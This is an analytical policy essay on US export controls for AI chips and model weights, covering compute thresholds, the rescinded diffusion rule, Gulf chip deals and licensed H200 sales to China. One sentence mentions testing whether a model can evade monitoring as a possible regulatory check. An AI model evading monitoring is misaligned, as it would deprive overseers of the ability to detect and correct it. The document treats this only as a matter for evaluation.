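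Reasoning models also do more computation each time they answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 10^14 operations to write 500 tokens, and about 10^16 if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, which may make its answer to a hard question much better. None of this computation counts as training. But it requires chips, so a company that steals a reasoning model's weights needs a lot of hardware to get the best results from them. Longer reasoning therefore makes a control on weights less complete and a control on chips more useful.

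Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", is harder to defend against. Training a student with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about 6% of the threshold, however much computation went into the teacher. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, because it can collect the answers through an ordinary customer account.

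ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They follow it partly through distillation, but they also copy methods that American companies have proved, buy similar training material and read published research. Spies can also steal secrets. Entry 4E091 addressed only the theft or resale of the model weights themselves, and mainly for copies stored abroad.

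### The case for keeping a compute threshold

Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, because the developer has to reserve the chips. It can measure the model's capability only after training, and the result depends on which tests it chooses and how much effort it puts into them. Training compute is also hard to hide completely, since a very large run needs a very large cluster for weeks or months. BIS can change a numerical threshold with a short amendment.

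The alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss varies with the data and with how a developer splits text into tokens, so it is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan warns that developers could game it. He would combine several checks, including benchmarks after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. A government can also name individual models, as a US order did in June 2026, but then it has to examine each one.

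McCandlish said that computing power remained an important basis for AI development, and that regulators should also look at what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research. He did not propose dropping compute thresholds. On this view, a compute threshold is a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and someone who has tested those models makes the decision.

That is a good argument for a low threshold in a reporting or testing law, where a mistake means some extra paperwork for a developer. It is weaker for entry 4E091, where the threshold came close to deciding the outcome. A Tier 2 company faced a presumption of denial for any closed model above the threshold unless the best published model had overtaken it. BIS could have licensed a harmless model, but only if the applicant overcame that presumption. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have caught more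 of the dangerous models but also led to more refusals for ordinary ones. BIS would have needed a second test, based on capability, to tell them apart.

### What the exclusion rewarded

Because the framework excluded published weights, critics could fairly say that it restricted careful transfers more than careless ones. The developer of the hypothetical model with one trillion active parameters would probably have been refused a license to send one copy to a bank in Warsaw. But it could have put the same file on a public website without a license, and both the bank and the Chinese military could have downloaded it. BIS stated that its conditions for approved operators did not prevent the intentional publication of weights.

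The rule exempted published model weights for several reasons. US export controls generally do not apply to published information, and requiring a license to publish would have raised serious questions about free speech. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, had recommended that the government monitor open-weight models before changing policy. Officials would collect evidence, including on the gap between open and closed models, and compare it with set thresholds. The exemption also gave a company like OpenAI little incentive to publish its weights, which are among its most valuable property, though the incentive was stronger for a developer that earned its money elsewhere.

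Chinese companies had their own reasons for publishing their models. DeepSeek released R1 a week after BIS announced the framework. By June 2026, the leading open-weight model on one widely used index was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to *AI Open Weight Models*. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion parameters per token, so Z.ai would have had to train it on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

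These releases weaken the complaint about publication in one respect. Entry 4E091 would not have covered GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 even without the exclusion, because training each model almost certainly took far fewer than 10^26 operations. If BIS had required a license to publish weights above the threshold, it would have applied to American and allied developers, while Chinese developers would have kept publishing.

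The threshold also would not have risen as BIS intended. Under the text of the regulation, it could rise above 10^26 operations only if matching the best published model took more compute than that. The Chinese developers kept improving their models with much smaller training runs, so on a literal reading the threshold would have stayed where it was in January 2025. A closed American model just above it could have fallen behind GLM-5.2 and still needed a license, though not under Thompson Hine's simpler reading.

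A company in Tier 2 would in practice have had to choose between a closed American model that it could only rent and a Chinese model, some months behind, that it could download and run on its own chips. That was a poor result for a framework meant to keep other countries using American AI. A stricter rule on publishing model weights would have made it worse by removing American open-weight models as an option.

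The Trump administration faced the same problem in 2026. An executive order of June 3 called for a framework for testing advanced models before release, and officials at first exempted open-weight models. In August, officials told AI companies that they were considering whether to include open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

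## The 2025 reversal and the Gulf agreements

Comments on the framework were due on May 15, 2025, which was also the main compliance date, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS abandoned the rule two days before the comment period ended. Opponents had been making their case outside the comment process, to an administration that took office five days after BIS published the rule.

ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD warned that the limits could push countries toward Chinese technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that 120 nations had learned they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. His opposition is notable because critics had called the framework a gift to Microsoft. The company stood to gain on smaller cloud rivals, but the framework also limited what it could build for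 its Tier 2 customers. Anthropic, however, publicly supported the framework in April 2025 and wanted a lower limit on small orders.

The European Commission welcomed the reversal. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, posed no security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. The law firm Miller & Chevalier also lists members of Congress among the rule's opponents.

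The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The second reason had better support, since the affected governments had complained publicly, while BIS offered no estimate of the harm to innovation.

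On the same day, BIS issued guidance on diversion and on Chinese chips. It warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" US export rules and told buyers to check that their suppliers had the required permissions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS removed the limits on Nvidia's sales and also discouraged customers from buying the main alternative.

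### What stayed in force

BIS went back to enforcing the controls as they stood in December 2024:

| Control on data center chips or models | May 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Upper-band chips for the roughly 40 countries listed since 2023 | License required |
| Upper-band chips for companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, anywhere abroad | License required |
| Upper-band chips for other buyers in countries like Poland, India or Malaysia | License requirement not enforced |
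| Country allocations and location ratios | Not enforced |
| Closed model weights | Not enforced |

The headquarters test in the second row caused a year of confusion. The framework had made it part of the new worldwide license requirement (Crowell & Moring, 2026), so when BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, an exporter could conclude that the test no longer applied either.

BIS corrected this reading only on May 31, 2026, when it said that the test predated the framework, so the decision not to enforce the framework had never covered the test (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Quartz (2026) describes the concern that Chinese companies had meanwhile bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, calls the gap a loophole and points to a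 surge in orders from Southeast Asia. It concedes that nobody knows how many of those chips went to Chinese firms, and the region was also building data centers for many other customers.

BIS has a reasonable defense, because lawyers were already telling clients in May 2025 that the controls on Chinese-owned buyers continued. But for a year, a seller who wanted to believe the controls had ended could plausibly argue that they had, and BIS could have settled the matter with a one-paragraph clarification.

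The rest of the framework stayed in the regulations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the framework "remains legally in effect" until BIS repeals it through a new regulation. The Commerce Department argued that its press release only described how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed, concluding that an instruction to ignore a whole regulation for everyone was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress, which could then have voted to reject it.

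After the decision, an American company selling 5,000 H100s to a Polish cloud provider in June 2025 would still have needed a license under the written regulation, even though BIS had said it would not ask for one. Pillsbury, another law firm, noted that the government has five years to bring a case, so a later administration could in theory still act in 2030. The seller could argue that it had relied on BIS's announcement, but Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their sales against the framework.

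It was also unclear whether buyers could still use the framework's license exceptions. GAO thought BIS had suspended them in practice along with the restrictions. A hospital in Riyadh that had planned to buy a few servers under the small-order exception could no longer be sure the exception was available.

### Would buyers have turned to Huawei?

The critics' best argument was that limits on American chips would get other countries used to Huawei's. A government that expects to run out of American chips has a reason to prepare an alternative, even a worse one. If it chooses Huawei, its orders help fund the company's next chip, and its programmers learn CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, the Nvidia software most AI developers use. Once their code runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips, they have less reason to return to Nvidia.

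Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. That is evidence that restrictions help local rivals, but Chinese buyers could not legally get Nvidia's best chips at all, whereas the rule would have let Tier 2 buyers get them within the caps.

Defenders replied that Huawei had little to sell. US controls kept it from buying the best chipmaking equipment and restricted its imports of high-bandwidth memory, while Chinese companies wanted more chips than it could make. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. Kessler had dropped the framework a month earlier, so he had no reason to help its defenders, but he had an interest in showing that the controls on China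 worked.

Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, reportedly performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 12,800. If all 200,000 chips were 910Cs, they would total 2.56 billion TPP, equivalent to about 162,000 H100s. That would fill three of the roughly 150 country allocations and leave no chips for China.

Output was growing, however. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. This implies higher production in 2025 than Kessler's figure, so even 2025 output is uncertain. At 12,800 TPP each, 600,000 chips are equivalent to about 485,000 H100s. That would be a substantial supply for smaller countries if Huawei could spare it.

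The best-known export plan did not go ahead. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day. Even if all of them had been 910Cs, they would have equaled about 2,400 H100s, or 5% of Malaysia's allocation under the framework.

Huawei's product had problems besides limited supply. Capacity's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reports that users complained about slow connections between Ascend chips and that some Huawei employees had raised concerns about CANN's performance. Those weaknesses matter most in large training clusters, the main thing the caps restricted.

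On this evidence, the defenders were right about the years the caps would have covered. Huawei could not have replaced the American chips that a large Gulf or Malaysian project would have lost. The critics may be right about the 2030s, since a buyer that starts with 3,000 Huawei chips can order 30,000 once Huawei is able to supply them. A cap that stayed flat while Huawei's output doubled would have become riskier each year.

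The popularity of Chinese open-weight models shows that Chinese developers can win users abroad. People often cite it as proof that the United States is losing this market, but it is poor evidence that Huawei can supply those users with chips. A company in Kuala Lumpur, for example, can download a DeepSeek model for free and run it on Nvidia hardware, which adds to Nvidia's sales.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

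Capacity reported that the administration planned to replace the caps with agreements negotiated country by country, but the two large negotiations were with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which had needed licenses since 2023 and still did. Buyers in Poland and Malaysia could order as many chips as they liked, so those countries had nothing to negotiate for.

President Trump was visiting the Gulf when BIS dropped the framework. Within hours Nvidia and AMD announced deals with Saudi Arabia. Nvidia said that Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, would start with 18,000 GB300s and buy several hundred thousand chips over five years. In the UAE, work began on an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until at least 2027. One-fifth would go to the Emirati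 company G42, and the rest to American companies operating there.

The licenses came six months later and covered far fewer chips. On November 19, 2025, the government authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That was about a third of what G42 was supposed to receive every year. American companies had separate licenses. Microsoft said that month that it could add GB300s equivalent to 60,400 of the older A100s to the chips it already had in the UAE.

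In March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) lists data centers, energy, chip factories and critical minerals among the Emirati investments. Spread evenly, the UAE's pledge comes to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual economic output, so it is safer to treat it as an ambition. The pledge also came before the chip agreement, so it is hard to say how much of it the UAE offered in exchange for chips.

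Outsiders know little about the security terms. Commerce said only that G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and people familiar with the approvals declined to give Bloomberg's reporter details (Hawkins, *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*). Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" that the two governments oversee together. Nobody outside the negotiations can check whether the terms are stricter than the 19 paragraphs that BIS published for approved operators in 2025.

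The largest project on the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster. G42 (2025) says that it is building the cluster for OpenAI, in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The intended user is American, but G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. A promise that Americans will use the chips does not determine who has physical access to them.

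In May 2026, a year after the agreement, the UAE's ambassador announced the first delivery under the November license. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) quotes him as saying that his country was "not hedging" and was committed to American technology. A diplomat in Washington could be expected to say this, but the UAE had waited a year without any known large purchase from Huawei. This is some evidence against the idea that delays quickly drive buyers to China.

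### A reward for the war with Iran

The UAE's position improved sharply in July 2026. It had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran in support of the US war there, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Emirati officials then asked the White House for better treatment under the export rules.

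BIS granted it on July 10. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country into a group of closer partners and named buyers that could receive AI chips without a license or any limit on quantity:

- **UAE government agencies**, including the armed forces. State-owned companies do not qualify through the government's approval.
- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42**, until April 6, 2027. To keep their approval after that, they must become US companies or apply again.
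- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. An Emirati company that was not on the list still needed a license for chips, while a Polish company did not, so the Journal overstated the change when it wrote that the UAE would now be treated like European countries. Holland & Knight notes that the November 2026 rule kept this arrangement.

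G42 reportedly plans to become an American company with mostly American investors. The plan shows a weakness in rules based on headquarters, because a company can change its legal home while its servers, staff and neighbors stay the same. A change of owners would matter more if Sheikh Tahnoon actually gave up control.

BIS expected the July rule to spare exporters about 50 license applications a year and estimated the paperwork savings at $950. Analysts quoted by the Journal thought the access could be worth billions of dollars.

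Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that fighting well against Iran does not prove that a country can keep a data center secure. The two do have little to do with each other. BIS also cited more relevant evidence, the UAE's export controls and the American officer BIS keeps there to monitor trade, but the country had both before the war. The war also made the UAE more dangerous for expensive hardware, since Iran had attacked the country with drones. Even so, Nvidia executive Ruth Berry said in October that the company's plans had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

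### The licenses compared with the caps

The CSIS conversion used earlier puts a GB300 at about 60,000 TPP. A license for 35,000 of them therefore equals 2.1 billion TPP, or about 133,000 H100s. The framework's limits look like this in the same chips:

| Limit or license | TPP | GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 13,167 |
| Allocation doubled by a government agreement | 1,580,000,000 | 26,333 |
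| One approved national operator, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 26,375 |
| **G42's or Humain's license, November 2025** | **2,100,000,000** | **35,000** |
| One approved national operator, mid-2026 | 2,690,250,000 | 44,837 |
| One approved national operator, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 71,212 |

The licensed volumes were within the range that the Biden administration had been prepared to accept from a trusted Gulf operator. Each license was 2.7 times the country's basic allocation, but G42 was the kind of company that would have applied for approved status. If BIS had approved it, its ceiling would have passed 35,000 GB300s before the first chips arrived in May 2026, and the framework would have allowed it twice as many by the end of that year.

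The announced chip volumes would not have fit within the framework's limits. G42's planned share of 100,000 chips a year would have come to 6 billion TPP if they were all GB300s. That is more in one year than the framework's 2027 ceiling of about 5.1 billion for everything an operator had installed in a country. The 400,000 chips a year meant for American companies would have been even harder to fit under the 7% location limit. To place one year's chips in the UAE, those companies would have needed the equivalent of 5.7 million GB300s between them worldwide.

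A GB300 draws roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rack, so 35,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts. That is about a third of the campus's first 200-megawatt stage and 1.4% of the planned 5 gigawatts. Ignoring cooling, filling the campus would take more than two million such chips. Since July 2026 the listed companies have been free to import these chips, if they can get them from Nvidia.

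### The replacement that Commerce withdrew

No replacement appeared for nine months after the May 2025 announcement. On February 26, 2026, the White House office that reviews regulations listed a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation". The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13, as Freifeld reported for Reuters.

The draft was surprisingly close to the rule it was meant to replace. It would have required US permission for nearly all exports of AI chips, to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Conditions became stricter as orders grew:

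1. Above 1,000 chips, a project would probably have needed prior US approval before it could seek a license, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The applicant would have had to disclose sensitive details such as the data center's purpose.
2. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government to the United States.
3. For 200,000 chips or more, Alper and Nellis reported, officials were considering investments in American data centers or security guarantees as a condition.

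The draft restored the worldwide license, the part of the framework that had annoyed the most countries, but dropped the tiers and the fixed national totals. An official said the rule had only ever been a draft, and a former official told Freifeld that its withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration.

The third condition was a mistake if Reuters described it correctly. A new data center in Texas does not stop anyone from stealing chips or model weights in Riyadh, so investment should not replace security. Commerce said at the time that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach used in the Gulf deals, which helps explain why investment and security appeared together.

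By August, officials were working on a narrower version of the diffusion rule aimed at rented computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. BIS published its rule on rented computing in November.

The administration also tried to increase exports directly. In July 2025, an executive order created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data center equipment, models, security and applications for particular countries, and the government can use loans and diplomacy to support the packages it selects. The program addresses the worry about Huawei better than lifting a cap does, because a country with little money or expertise needs help to buy and run the hardware. Export controls still apply, so a package for Saudi Arabia needs chip licenses.

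### Deals or published caps

The Gulf agreements gave the United States leverage mainly because the 2023 rule still required licenses to export chips there. The administration could bargain by offering to lift that restriction, which it had stopped enforcing almost everywhere else. The UAE pledged $1.4 trillion and still had to wait for chips, while Malaysia imported them without offering Washington anything.

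The conditions the administration set in the Gulf are open to question. Under the Diffusion Rule's framework, a government could double its chip allocation only by promising to protect the chips. In the Gulf, the administration weighed investment, help in the war and security, and officials never said how much each counted. This approach gives a president more to bargain with, but a partner that has invested money or carried out airstrikes may feel entitled to leniency if a server goes missing.

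The deals moved slowly, with six months between the agreement and the licenses and nearly six more before delivery. G42 might have waited just as long under the framework, which set no deadline for decisions on Tier 2 companies. Small buyers would have been better off with the small-order exception, because an Emirati clinic that needs 16 chips can't rely on diplomats to negotiate for it.

Companies can plan around a published number more easily than a negotiated deal, but only if the number lasts. The framework's numbers were dropped four months after publication, so companies that had redesigned their projects to fit them had wasted their effort. The deals proved no more stable, since G42's free access to chips lasts nine months unless BIS extends it, which is a short time for a company building a 1 GW cluster.

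The caps were fairer than the Gulf deals, despite their crude tiers. India could see that it had the same allocation as the UAE and argue that it deserved more. The Gulf deals favored countries that could offer vast sums, and they raised a suspicion of conflict of interest that a formula would not have raised. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Kessler told Congress that he had not discussed the UAE's chips with the family or the company's executives. Because the government published neither the criteria for the deals nor their security terms, other countries cannot tell whether they could have earned the same treatment.

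## The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China

The administration also bargained with China over chips. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia in an is-informed letter that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to fall outside the 2023 thresholds. Using a letter meant that BIS did not have to rewrite entry 3A090. AMD's MI308 needed a license too. Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China* puts the cost of the license requirement at $5.5 billion for Nvidia and about $800 million for AMD.

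Three months later, officials assured Nvidia and AMD that they would grant the licenses. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that Trump's team had insisted during trade talks that the H20 was not up for discussion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then called the restriction a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London, where it wanted China to export more rare-earth minerals.

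In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China. The arrangement was legally questionable because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control act forbids fees for license applications. It raised little money because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20.

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, with 25% going to the government. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed, so it has 6.7 times the H20's TPP, and it has more and faster memory than either chip. This time the government chose to collect its share through an import tariff. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes a 25% tariff on H200s that enter the United States on their way to China. Chips made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through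 the United States first.

### Limits on arithmetic and memory

On January 15, 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP of less than 21,000 and "total DRAM bandwidth" of less than 6,500 GB/s. Sellers still need a license for every sale. Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined speed of all the chip's connections to DRAM, its working memory.

By their published or widely reported speeds, the main chips compare like this:

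| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. It seems to have set the TPP limit to fit the MI325X, which is only 0.4% below it. Unlike the 2023 thresholds, the new rule also limits memory bandwidth, but the H200 is well below that limit.

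Nvidia also wanted to sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its newer Blackwell chips. The news site Forkast reported in July 2026 that the government was still reviewing it. If the B30A has half the performance of a GB300, as reported, its TPP is about 30,000 at 4 bits and 20,000 at 16 bits. It would exceed the limit only because the regulations use the highest value.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped directly from Taiwan and for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. ByteDance therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Beijing than for one in Malaysia. This difference makes little sense as a security measure, since US officials can probably inspect a site in Malaysia more easily. Requiring chips to ship from the United States does ensure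 that they pass through US customs, where the government can collect the tariff.

### Half of American sales

The rule also limits the aggregate TPP of a product exported to China and Macau to 50% of the aggregate TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the United States. BIS counts US shipments from the product's launch to the date of the license application. Every unit of a product has the same TPP, so the seller can count chips instead of adding up TPP.

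Suppose a company has sold 400,000 units of a chip in the United States when it first applies. It later sells another 100,000 there, and then its American customers switch to a newer model:

| Application | US sales since launch | Ceiling for China and Macau | Already exported there | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400,000 | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Six months later | 500,000 | 250,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
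| A year later | 500,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 0 |

For every two chips the company sells for use in the United States, it can sell one more to China. The ceiling never falls, because it is based on total sales since launch. The company can use all of it at once. In the example, Chinese buyers could receive 200,000 chips in the first month, even if the American sales took two years. Chips that an American cloud company installs in Malaysia do not raise the ceiling, because they are not for use in the United States.

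The ratio ensures that American customers have received at least twice as many of each chip as Chinese customers. It does not limit China's total computing power, because each chip has its own ceiling, which is high if the chip sells well in the United States. The framework's flat country allocation had the opposite fault of not rising as the market grew. A fixed limit alongside the ratio would have given BIS some control over the total.

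The ratio also excludes chips made only for China. The H20 is far below both performance limits, but Nvidia does not sell it to American customers, and the rule caps sales to China at half of US sales. A seller that wants to use the rule has to offer China a chip that Americans also buy. This reverses the incentive of 2022 and 2023, when Nvidia made special versions for China.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether sellers comply, because Nvidia and AMD do not publish unit sales by country for each chip.

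### Supply, testing and customers

Applicants must certify that their exports will not delay any American order for advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. They must also certify that making chips for China will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for US users. The second condition is hard to meet when factories are full. *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that Nvidia restarted H200 production for China in March 2026. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so BIS would have had to decide whether Nvidia could otherwise have used that capacity for American orders.

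An independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before export. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in the sale. It can choose a sample from each batch, and it checks the TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and transfer rate against the application. The test would catch a seller who shipped a faster chip under the H200's name, but it does not show who will use the chips. Testing in the United States also gave Beijing a reason for suspicion. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* mentions Chinese concern that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

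The customer conditions resemble those for approved operators under the 2025 framework, but they apply to data centers in China. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users and describe the buyer's physical security. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited organizations from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran.

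A buyer that rents out computing capacity may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone the license application did not name, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba rents out capacity and publishes the weights of many of its models. On a literal reading, it could not publish a model it trained on licensed H200s. The 2025 framework's control on American models, which BIS abandoned, had exempted published weights, so this condition is stricter in that respect.

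BIS has few ways to enforce the rule inside China. It relies mainly on the exporter, who relies on the buyer. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), published on a conservative news site, quotes a congressional committee as saying that the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every Nvidia and AMD application. Reuters reported that a Chinese university on a US export blacklist bought H200s in October 2026. If the report is correct, the checks failed to stop the kind of sale they were meant to prevent.

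Chinese buyers also commented on the terms. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) describes testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, that Commerce sent Nvidia its proposed license conditions in early 2026, Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and he relayed their edits to US agencies. Commerce replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants. Asking a buyer whether it can carry out a condition is reasonable, but nobody has established whether Commerce weakened any conditions in response to the edits.

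### What the United States licensed and China accepted

From December 2025 to May 11, 2026, BIS approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million AI chips that companies asked to sell to China. These figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, split evenly between Nvidia and AMD, and 75,000 Nvidia chips for Alibaba. The Pentagon had put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, and it added Alibaba in June 2026, after BIS had approved Alibaba's chips.

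Approvals of this size would satisfy the 50% ratio only if American customers had received about 1.76 million chips of the same models. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists approvals of about 75,000 AMD chips each for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and for the ride-hailing company DiDi. If all 225,000 were MI325Xs, AMD would have had to ship 450,000 of that model to US customers first.

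None of the approved chips had been shipped to China by May 11. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports that Chinese companies held back after guidance from Beijing. In July, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing gave ByteDance and Tencent its first import approvals in August. Most of each company's chips had to stay outside the mainland. Keeping them in Hong Kong could satisfy both governments, because it is outside the mainland but US export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020. Financial Express, citing Reuters, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies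 had received about 10,000 each.

The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter ending October 25. At roughly $25,000 per chip, the price CSIS used for H100s, that is about 96,000 chips. A stock of 600,000 would be worth $15 billion. Nvidia may not have counted chips still awaiting delivery as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

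On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s and related chips to China. It gave no reason and left the chips out of its sales forecast. The rule still allows such sales, so Nvidia could resume them if it has licenses and the Chinese government lets the chips in.

### The arguments over selling

Nvidia has the clearest interest in these sales. Huang estimated that China's AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026. MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips* cites analysts who thought the administration's plans could bring Nvidia up to $30 billion in a year. A 25% share of that would give the government $7.5 billion. Actual sales were much smaller, at $2.4 billion in one quarter, or about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue that quarter.

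Trump also argued that selling H200s would keep American chipmakers ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. The administration added that H200s were generations behind the latest chips, as Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports.

Beijing's response supports half of Trump's argument. It held back H200 imports while encouraging companies to use domestic processors, which suggests that it also expected the imports to take sales from Chinese chipmakers. But the United States cannot make China dependent by offering to sell, because Beijing can admit enough chips to relieve a shortage and block the rest to protect Huawei's market.

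The case against selling depends on how much computing power the chips would add. If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, they would total about 13.9 billion TPP, nearly 18 times the three-year allocation the framework had offered Poland or India. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German investors' article, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China will have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026. The approved chips would equal about half of that.

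They also equal 1.8 times the output that Huawei reportedly planned for its best chip in 2026. Huawei could not meet Chinese demand, so many of the H200s would have added to its chips instead of replacing them. A single buyer was allowed 75,000 H200s, enough to perform 10^26 operations, the framework's threshold for controlled model weights, in about 39 days at 40% of peak 16-bit speed.

The fact that the chips are older is a weak defense of the sales at these quantities, since 2.3 H200s match the TPP of one B200. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Nvidia replied that the licenses had strict conditions and limited volumes.

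On these estimates, approving so many chips was a mistake, though Beijing prevented most of the consequences. If all of Nvidia's sales in the October quarter were H200s, they would have added about 6% to China's estimated total. A smaller program might have kept some Chinese developers on Nvidia's software while reducing the American lead by less.

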